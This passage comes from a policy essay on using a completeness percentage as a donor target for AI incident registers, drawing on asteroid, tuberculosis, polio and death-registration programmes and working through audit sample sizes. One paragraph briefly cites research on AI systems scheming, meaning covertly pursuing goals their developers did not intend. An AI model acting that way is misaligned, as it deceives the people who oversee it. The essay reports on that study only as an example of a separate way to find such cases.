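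Experts still disagree about what share of the near-Earth objects covered by the law has been found. In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, Grav (2023) estimated 38 percent for objects over 140 metres. Nesvorný and colleagues gave about 35 percent for objects brighter than *H* = 22, a common stand-in for that size. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives 47 percent, citing work by Nesvorný's team.

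Official estimates of the share of asteroids found have also been inconsistent. A NASA manager estimated about 15 percent in 2009, according to *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*. The 2014 audit gave about 10 percent, although NASA had found more asteroids since 2009. The 2025 audit then put the figure for September 2014 at 24 percent. Later discoveries can't have raised the 2014 figure, so the change must come from a different total or a different way of counting. To measure progress, NASA would have to recalculate every past year's figure with its latest model.

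These disagreements are much smaller than those over AI incidents. Undiscovered asteroids also probably have orbits like those of known ones, according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, which compares its estimate of how often asteroids hit Earth with earlier estimates. The comparison is weak evidence because the paper's estimate rests on three impacts in a simulation, and the simulated asteroids came from a model fitted to telescope detections.

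### Whether the goal moved NASA's budget

The 2005 law set a new goal but had no visible effect on spending for years. NASA's asteroid programme received about $4 million a year from fiscal year 2002 to 2009. NASA thought it needed $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years, or roughly $53 million to $83 million a year. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said Congress had "failed to provide specific funding".

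NASA's planetary defense budget began to rise after 2010. The table's figures come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Dreier was then head of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for this spending.

| Fiscal year | Requested, $ million | Received, $ million | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | None |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | White House planned to send astronauts to an asteroid |
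| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | Same plan |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | Same plan |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA proposed moving an asteroid into lunar orbit; Chelyabinsk impact |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | $98 million went to a test of deflecting an asteroid |

Dreier attributes the jumps in the 2011 and 2014 requests largely to human spaceflight. NASA needed to find asteroids that astronauts could visit, and said so in its budget requests. The National Research Council also made a scientific case for more money in a report in early 2010. These advocates could cite the goal, but it had already existed for five years before they made their case.

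In February 2013 an 18-metre asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring more than 1,000 people. The funding doubled in 2014, but Dreier points out that the White House had finalised its request before the explosion. Congress voted on the money afterwards, so the explosion could have made it more generous. However, it gave NASA exactly what it had requested, as it had in the two previous years, so the table provides no evidence that Chelyabinsk helped.

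Much of the later budget growth went to the deflection test rather than to searching. In 2019 the test received $98 million, leaving $59 million for observations. Observation funding was still 16 times the 2009 budget, but the programme's total budget had grown to 42 times its 2009 level. Dreier suspects that Congress funded the test partly because the Maryland laboratory that ran it needed a new planetary mission.

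The best evidence for the goal's influence comes from NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA designed to find objects over 140 metres. In 2020 NASA's auditors recommended that it ask Congress for the money to meet the 2005 goal. NASA agreed, and in November 2022 it committed to building the telescope. In a law passed that year, Congress acknowledged that NASA had missed the goal. According to the 2025 audit, Congress also told NASA to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it has found 90 percent of these objects. The National Space Society, another advocacy group, cited the goal when it lobbied for the telescope.

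The funding that followed was large but unsteady. NASA expected to need $174.2 million for the telescope in 2023 but got $90 million. Funding constraints delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. For 2026 the White House requested $266.3 million and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects that all planetary defence spending will fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, even though the search will continue for years after that.

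The telescope should find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and NASA hopes to reach 90 percent within 12 years. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new ground-based telescope, should find about 72 percent of near-Earth objects that size, according to *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025). The goal may therefore be met about 20 years late.

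Nobody can know what NASA would have spent without the goal. The record suggests that the goal did little by itself, then helped to justify one expensive telescope once auditors and advocates could show how far behind NASA was. The 2025 audit praises the goal for having a measure, a target and a deadline, unlike NASA's promise to "increase" its contributions to international cooperation, which is too vague for anyone to show that NASA has broken it.

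### Tuberculosis and the uncertain denominator

In 1991 WHO's governing assembly asked countries to meet two tuberculosis targets by 2000. They were to detect 70 percent of new cases of the most infectious form, in which bacteria are visible in sputum under a microscope, and to cure 85 percent of the cases they detected. Countries missed the deadline, and WHO moved it to 2005. In 2005 they detected about 60 percent of new cases.

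The detection rate is the number of cases that health services report divided by the estimated number of new cases. Most of the worst-affected countries had no direct way to measure the number of new cases. For some of them, WHO relied on experts' opinions of what share of cases the health services were finding, which made the calculation circular. If a country reports 50,000 cases and experts guess that this is half, WHO estimates 100,000 new cases and calculates a detection rate of 50 percent, which is the same figure the experts guessed.

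Indonesia appeared to have reached the 70 percent target for detecting tuberculosis because the total number of cases had been underestimated. It had reported about 325,000 cases out of an estimated 460,000. After a national survey tested a sample of the population in 2013 and 2014, WHO raised its estimate to about 1 million new cases a year. The detection rate fell to about a third, although health workers were finding as many patients as before. A government that had promised 70 percent would have had a good reason not to pay for the survey, since the result could show that it had missed the target.

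The target also rewarded only some kinds of searching. Children with tuberculosis rarely have visible bacteria in their sputum, so a clinic that found more of these children would not have raised the rate.

WHO later extended the measure to all forms of tuberculosis. Its current strategy, adopted in 2014, prioritizes reducing deaths, new cases and patients' costs. WHO still uses the old ratio, now called "treatment coverage", with a target of 90 percent. For 2023 it estimated 10.8 million new cases, of which countries reported 8.2 million, or 76 percent. The estimate's range of 10.1 to 11.7 million new cases puts coverage between 70 and 81 percent.

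Spending on tuberculosis grew after the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002. But the fund was created because of concern about all three diseases, especially AIDS, so the rise is poor evidence that the 70 percent target attracted money.

### Polio and the paralysis that isn't polio

Only about one polio infection in 200 causes lasting paralysis, so health authorities cannot easily count infections. The polio eradication programme instead tests whether its surveillance would detect a case. Doctors must report every child under 15 whose limbs suddenly become weak and floppy, whatever the suspected cause. Other illnesses, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, produce the same symptoms, so surveillance should find at least one case a year per 100,000 children even where there is no polio.

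A country with 10 million children should therefore find at least 100 cases of non-polio paralysis a year. If it finds only 40, it would probably miss many polio cases too. If it finds 120 and laboratories detect no poliovirus in any of them, the absence of polio is more believable. Countries must also collect two stool samples from at least 80 percent of these children within 14 days of the start of paralysis, because a laboratory can't rule out polio without these samples.

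The background cases serve the same purpose as planted reports in a test of a register's editors, but they are real and test every step from the child's home to the laboratory. They don't show what percentage of cases a country finds, because the true background rate varies between countries. A country that reports two cases per 100,000 may still have missed some.

A good national rate can also hide a district with no surveillance. In 2016, after almost two years without a known case, Nigeria found wild polio in Borno, a state where insurgents had cut off many communities. Genetic analysis indicated that the virus had been circulating undetected for about five years. Nigeria's national rate of non-polio paralysis had been well above the minimum throughout that period.

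A country that falls short of the surveillance standard can keep its region from being certified free of polio. An independent commission certifies a region only if surveillance there is good enough to give convincing evidence of three years without wild virus. The standard has probably directed some money towards surveillance for this reason, but donors pay for the programme because they want to eradicate the disease.

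### Deaths that nobody registers

The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals include an indicator for the proportion of countries that register all births and at least 80 percent of deaths. WHO estimated in 2021 that about 40 percent of the world's deaths go unregistered, and that African countries register only about 10 percent of theirs.

Demographers can estimate the missing deaths because everyone who reaches a given age was once younger, and leaves the population only by dying or moving away. Consider everyone aged 60 or over. The group gains people as they turn 60 and loses them as they die, so if few people migrate:

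rate of entry = growth rate + registered death rate ÷ completeness

A census provides the rate at which people enter an age group, and the civil register provides the group's registered death rate. The growth rate and the completeness of the register are still unknown. Demographers can find both by using a second age group, if the whole population grows at the same rate and the register is equally complete for all adults.

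| Age group | Entering each year, per 1,000 | Registered deaths, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and over | 40 | 10 |
| 60 and over | 80 | 30 |

In this invented example, the older group's rate of entry is higher by 40 and its registered death rate by 20. Dividing 20 by 40 gives a completeness of 50 percent, and the growth rate is 20 per 1,000. In practice demographers use many age groups, and newer versions of the method compare two censuses so that growth can differ by age. War, heavy migration and exaggerated ages can still ruin the estimate. To estimate deaths among young children, demographers usually ask mothers in surveys how many children they have had and how many have died.

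The indicator is a blunt way to encourage progress. A country that raises death registration from 20 to 79 percent does not raise the indicator, while one that goes from 79 to 80 percent can. Countries face no penalty for missing the 2030 deadline. Donors have paid for better civil registers, but registers also help people prove their identity and inherit property, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the 80 percent target.

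### The four programmes compared

| | Is the population stable? | Is the total estimated independently? | Who measures? | What happened after a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Yes, over decades | Partly, from repeat detections and simulated surveys | NASA and outside astronomers, many with NASA funding | Congress required annual reports and gave a telescope priority |
| Tuberculosis | No, new cases occur every year | In some countries, from population surveys; in others, partly from the reports themselves | WHO, using governments' reports | WHO moved the deadline and later changed the main measures |
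| Polio | No, and the aim is zero | No total is needed; the test uses an expected background rate | Governments, with review by independent commissions | The region cannot be certified |
| Deaths | No, but the number usually changes slowly | Often, from censuses and surveys | Governments and UN agencies | The deadline is 2030, with no penalty |

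## Using a completeness percentage as a funding target for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed a target of this kind for AI incidents, but a few proposals come close. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the UK government to find the most worrying gaps in reporting to ensure "effective coverage of priority incidents". *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, asks for "a more robust incident tracking and reporting ecosystem". Neither phrase includes a number, so a donor could not tell when either goal had been met. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argues that donors should agree indicators in writing before they send money, ask the grantee how likely each one is, and score them once a year. A completeness percentage would fit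 this scheme, though he doesn't mention one.

### The case for a percentage

A foundation could promise to support AI incident reporting until the public registers hold half of all incidents of some kind. The goal is easy to understand, and a series such as 20, 28 and 35 percent would show whether the funding was helping. The number of incidents added would not show this, because it leaves out how many are still missing. Lewars describes a grantee that boasted of making 20 policy recommendations, although governments had fully or partly adopted only a fifth of them. He also cites a survey in which 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

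A long-term target, such as one for 2035, would also still apply after journalists lose interest in familiar failures. Donors who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive could all support the target, since people need to know about wrongful arrests and robotaxi crashes either way. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* similarly argues that laws can address "specific, observable failure modes" without requiring legislators to settle what superintelligent AI might do.

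This last advantage is smaller than it looks, because a register that takes 15 years to become useful is worth little to a donor who expects the decisive AI systems within five years.

Simplicity is also a drawback, because simple claims lose their caveats when people repeat them. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal 2026 blog post on the AIID's website that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A completeness figure of "1 to 17 percent" might well reach the public as 17 percent.

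### A total that keeps growing

Astronomers who find an asteroid keep it in the catalogue, and the number of asteroids barely changes. AI incidents happen afresh every year, and probably more of them each time. If incidents double yearly while recording grows by 30 percent, completeness falls quickly:

| Year | Incidents that occurred | Incidents recorded | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
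| One year later | 20,000 | 2,600 | 13% |
| Two years later | 40,000 | 3,380 | 8.5% |

In general, after *n* years:

completeness = starting completeness × (growth in recording ÷ growth in incidents)ⁿ

If completeness starts at 20 percent, and each year the staff record 30 percent more incidents while actual incidents double, completeness after two years is 20 percent × (1.3 ÷ 2)², or about 8.5 percent. The staff would be recording 69 percent more incidents a year than at the start, but their funder would see completeness fall by more than half. They would have to double their output every year to stay at 20 percent. To reach 40 percent in five years, they would have to record 64 times as many incidents a year as at the start.

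The assumed doubling isn't extreme. The number of crashes in the federal file on automated vehicles nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm tripled over the same period, although poor responses grew by only about 70 percent. The yearly counts in Stanford's AI Index grew by about 55 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. No one knows how fast the true number of incidents grew. If it doubled each year, completeness fell by 39 percent over those two years, but if it grew by 40 percent a year, completeness rose by 24 percent.

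It is also unclear why a complete list of common harms would be useful. Mengesha and colleagues argue that some harms, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes, are too widespread for individual incident reports, and that others are too private. Researchers need surveys and company data to study these harms. A random sample of 1,000 wrongly refused loans would give a regulator most of the information in a list of a million. Completeness matters most when each missing case could need its own response, as with the asteroid catalogue, where a missing asteroid could be the one that hits Earth.

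### Changing definitions and missing catastrophes

A 20-year target needs a definition of an AI incident that lasts 20 years. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the AIID "still constantly refines" its criteria after eight years. A profile by the Mozilla Foundation, which has funded the organisation behind the database, describes the database's staff and volunteers debating whether a fake image of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket counted as AI harm. The image was a joke, but it fooled thousands of people.

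Changes in AI technology also affect the count. Once most billing software contains a language model, ordinary billing errors may count as AI incidents, and the total will jump even though customers are no worse off. A funder could keep the definition fixed, but it would become outdated. A definition written in 2015 would probably have had no category for AI agents that break into other companies' systems.

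Some funders care most about catastrophes that could kill thousands of people or more, and the record of past failures does not put a useful limit on that risk. Suppose a register is 100 percent complete and ten years pass without a catastrophe. Even if the risk stayed constant, the 95 percent upper confidence limit would be 0.3 catastrophes a year, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in ten years is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year is 26 percent. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant, since new systems can do things that older ones could not.

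Minor incidents sometimes give warning of major ones, which is a good reason to look for those particular incidents, but a general completeness target would not direct funding to them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. It argues that news-based databases are badly suited to finding these cases, because many are technical and kill nobody, and proposes a separate method based on public evidence. A hundred newly recorded scheming cases would barely change a percentage whose denominator included millions of bad chatbot replies, so a donor worried about catastrophe would do better to fund that kind of search than to fund a higher percentage.

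### Raising the figure without finding more harm

A register that holds 200 of an estimated 1,000 incidents could raise its completeness from 20 to 30 percent without finding another serious incident. Its managers could narrow the definition of an incident, file 100 trivial reports, or adopt an estimate of about 667 for the total. If plausible estimates of the total range from 500 to 2,000, they could report any figure between 10 and 40 percent and cite a credible source for it.

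They could also change what counts as one record. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. Switching to one record per victim would add records without covering any more campaigns.

Independent audits block most of these tricks. If an auditor finds incidents herself and then looks them up, trivial entries won't match anything in her sample. But if she always used the same source, such as California's collision reports, the managers could import the whole file and score nearly 100 percent while telling the public nothing new. They would also have a reason to oppose thorough audits, just as a tuberculosis target gave governments a reason not to pay for surveys.

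### How many audited incidents would show progress

Even an honest rise can be hard to see. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be a register's completeness in two years. A funder might want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the change if it is real, and a significance level of 5 percent, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing changed. The corresponding values on the normal curve are 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of incidents to audit in each year is roughly:

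*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 20 to 30 percent:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

The sample has to be much larger if the change is small or the register is sparse.

| Change in completeness | Audited incidents needed in each year |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 80 |
| 80% to 90% | 200 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |

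Audit size here means the number of incidents found, and finding them requires searching more records than that. At the benefits agency where 3 percent of decisions were wrong, auditors would have to recheck about 9,700 decisions a year to find 290 mistakes. The US health inspector general's two hospital audits, which found 293 and 266 harmful events, were about the right size, but they covered patients ten years apart, in 2008 and 2018. An AI audit would have to match that effort every year.

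The formula also assumes that the incidents are independent. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that a single platform or product can generate many incidents, and a register that covers one of them is likely to cover others. If ten companies each had 29 of the 290 incidents, with a correlation of only 0.05 between incidents at the same company, the auditor would need 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4 times as many incidents, or about 700.

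A funder could wait several years to learn whether a general target was working. If growth in AI use was reducing completeness, the audits might detect the fall before anyone had time to improve the register.

### Targets with a better shape

A completeness target would work better if it covered one severe, well-defined category of incident. Deaths and hospital admissions are few enough to investigate individually, and they leave records outside the AI industry. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, a critic of a broad federal database, told Bloomberg Government for *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that reporting should focus on "critical incidents involving very specific capabilities". But funders may choose whatever is easiest to count. Robotaxi crashes already have two official sets of records, while nobody keeps one for people whom a hiring program wrongly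 rejected.

A maximum reporting delay would be easier to check than completeness. A funder might ask that 90 percent of a register's entries appear within 60 days of the incident. The editors could meet this target by working faster, but also by refusing late reports. If 80 of 100 entries arrived on time, rejecting the other 20 would raise the score from 80 to 100 percent and make the register less complete. A better target would be the share of independently audited incidents that reached the register within the limit, because a rejected report would then count as a miss.

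A grantee can promise a yearly independent audit without knowing what it will find. Lewars would classify the audit as an activity, and he warns donors not to accept activities in place of outcomes. That is a fair objection to a tenth audit that nobody has acted on, but the first audit of an unmeasured harm is different because it produces the baseline that any later target needs.

The share of planted reports that editors accept would make a poor funding target. It doesn't cover incidents that nobody reports, and editors whose budget depended on it would learn to look for the planted reports.

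Abraham and colleagues suggest another long-term goal, in which incidents are rare and mild relative to how much people use the technology. This is closer to what most donors ultimately want. Complete reporting is only a means to that end, and it would be a poor result if harm from AI kept growing.

### One target written out in full

Robotaxi injuries make a reasonable first stratum. The following target covers collisions in 2028, with 2026 as the baseline.

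| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Event | A collision on a public road in California that killed someone or put them in hospital, and in which at least one car was driving itself with no human responsible for supervising it. Each collision counts once, however many people it hurt. |
| Record | An entry in the AI Incident Database within 90 days of the collision, giving the operator, the day and the place |
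| Threshold | At least 80 percent of the 2028 collisions that the auditor finds |
| Auditor | A university injury-research group that the funder chooses and pays, with no income from the database or any robotaxi company. It searches hospital, ambulance and police records before it looks at the database. |
| Date | The auditor publishes the baseline by 30 September 2027 and the result by 30 September 2029, whether or not the database met the target. |
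| Revising the total | If new evidence changes the number of collisions, the auditor recalculates both years by the same method and publishes the old and new figures together. A new definition starts a new series. |

The database would have to provide information that the federal crash file lacks, since that file gives the month of each crash but not the day. The work should also be manageable. If injuries tripled, the editors might have to add a hundred entries, compared with millions for poor chatbot replies.

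Suppose the auditor finds 50 qualifying collisions in 2026, ten of which were in the database on time, so completeness is 20 percent. For 2028 she finds 80, of which 66 were there on time, and the database meets the target with 82.5 percent. A hospital then discovers a batch of misfiled records, which adds ten collisions, including two that the database had recorded on time. The revised figure is 68 out of 90, or 76 percent, which misses the target. The funder should decide in advance how to handle such a revision. It could honour any payment that depended on the first result and use the revised figure to set the next target.

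This target would not show how well the database covers chatbot harms, or whether robotaxis are becoming safer.

### Who would pay, and who would measure

The AIID could not easily pay for such an audit itself. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the AI databases in its *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* as reliant on volunteers and "inconsistent funding from donations". Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that runs the AIID. Cause IQ, a directory of American non-profits, lists no full-time employees at the Collaborative and a $550,000 grant to it from the Waking Up Foundation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024), the Digital Safety Research Institute also became a partner that year.

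Costs are rising as more people use the data. McGregor reports in *Funding the AIID* (2026) that users downloaded enough data in one month to copy the complete database nearly 80,000 times. He doubts that philanthropy suits long-term maintenance and hopes to raise money from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. He offers sponsors benefits including "direct input into the development of the database".

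Sponsorship need not give companies influence over individual entries. But these sponsors sell help with AI risk, so they have an interest in which risks the database emphasises, and their clients may appear in it. If the database also calculated its own completeness, and its grants depended on the result, it would have a second conflict of interest. The funder should therefore pay the auditor directly, under a contract that guarantees publication of the result. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety organisations, mentions that AI has largely lacked the independent auditors found in finance. An auditor of incident registers would fill part of that gap.

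Governments could pay instead. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would direct the federal standards agency NIST to set up a voluntary reporting programme, and it supports a national database, according to the House Science Committee's summary. The Federation of American Scientists considers the existing non-governmental registers better suited to public accountability than to government use, because their scope and reliability are limited. A government register would still need an outside auditor, since an agency may not want to reveal how much it has missed. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, and that agency could also do the audits if another body ran the register.

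The best evidence of demand comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who gathered 42 consultations and 44 survey responses from 57 people. Forty of the 44 survey respondents rated the need for better ways to estimate how types of incident are changing at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 42 said they would use published results if they trusted them. They wanted a reproducible method, clear inclusion criteria, consistency over time and an open account of what was missing, all of which a good completeness estimate would require.

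The paper reports that respondents found it hard to know which risks were increasing, but on its printed scale 23 people chose the easy end and only 13 the hard end. The scale may be printed backwards. The survey also had no question about whether anyone would pay for a completeness percentage, and McGregor is one of the paper's authors. The survey shows interest in better information on trends, but not demand for this target.

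### Audits and data access before a target

Funders have a strong reason to pay for audits and data access before setting a target percentage. For most AI harms, nobody knows whether the registers hold 10 percent of incidents or 0.01 percent, so a 50 percent target set today might require a fivefold improvement or a 5,000-fold one.

Access to company data could make the audits much cheaper. Srivastava and Sah call partnerships with the organisations that deploy AI "the most direct path" to the missing denominators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that outsiders cannot analyse incidents while the records stay inside companies. A few agreements might cover many incidents, because recorded incidents are concentrated in a few companies. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that reports to the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Apart from the paper's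 own aims, practitioners' most common request in the consultations was for more incident data and better ways to search it.

Companies may not open those records for money alone, because they fear lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, a non-profit, told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed reporting system reduces that risk, because a company that takes part in safety monitoring and acts on the lessons has evidence that it behaved reasonably. That may be true of careful companies, but a careless company's records could be used against it in court. Careless companies would therefore have more reason to withhold their records, which auditors need most, so voluntary access would probably make AI look safer than it is.

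Supporters of a target can reply that it might attract money for audits, as the asteroid goal eventually helped to justify a telescope. But that took more than a decade, and astronomers already had a reasonable estimate of how many asteroids there were to find. Advocates of an AI target have no such estimate for incidents, so they would end up arguing about the total.

A funder can still demand measurable progress in the meantime. Following Lewars, it could ask a grantee to assign probabilities to a few results before receiving the money. The grantee might give a 40 percent chance that at least one large AI company will let outside auditors sample its logs by the end of 2027, and a 70 percent chance that the auditors will publish a baseline for one severe harm by the end of 2028. If no large company allows the sampling by the deadline, the funder will know that it needs to support a change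 in the law or choose a harm that hospitals and courts already record.
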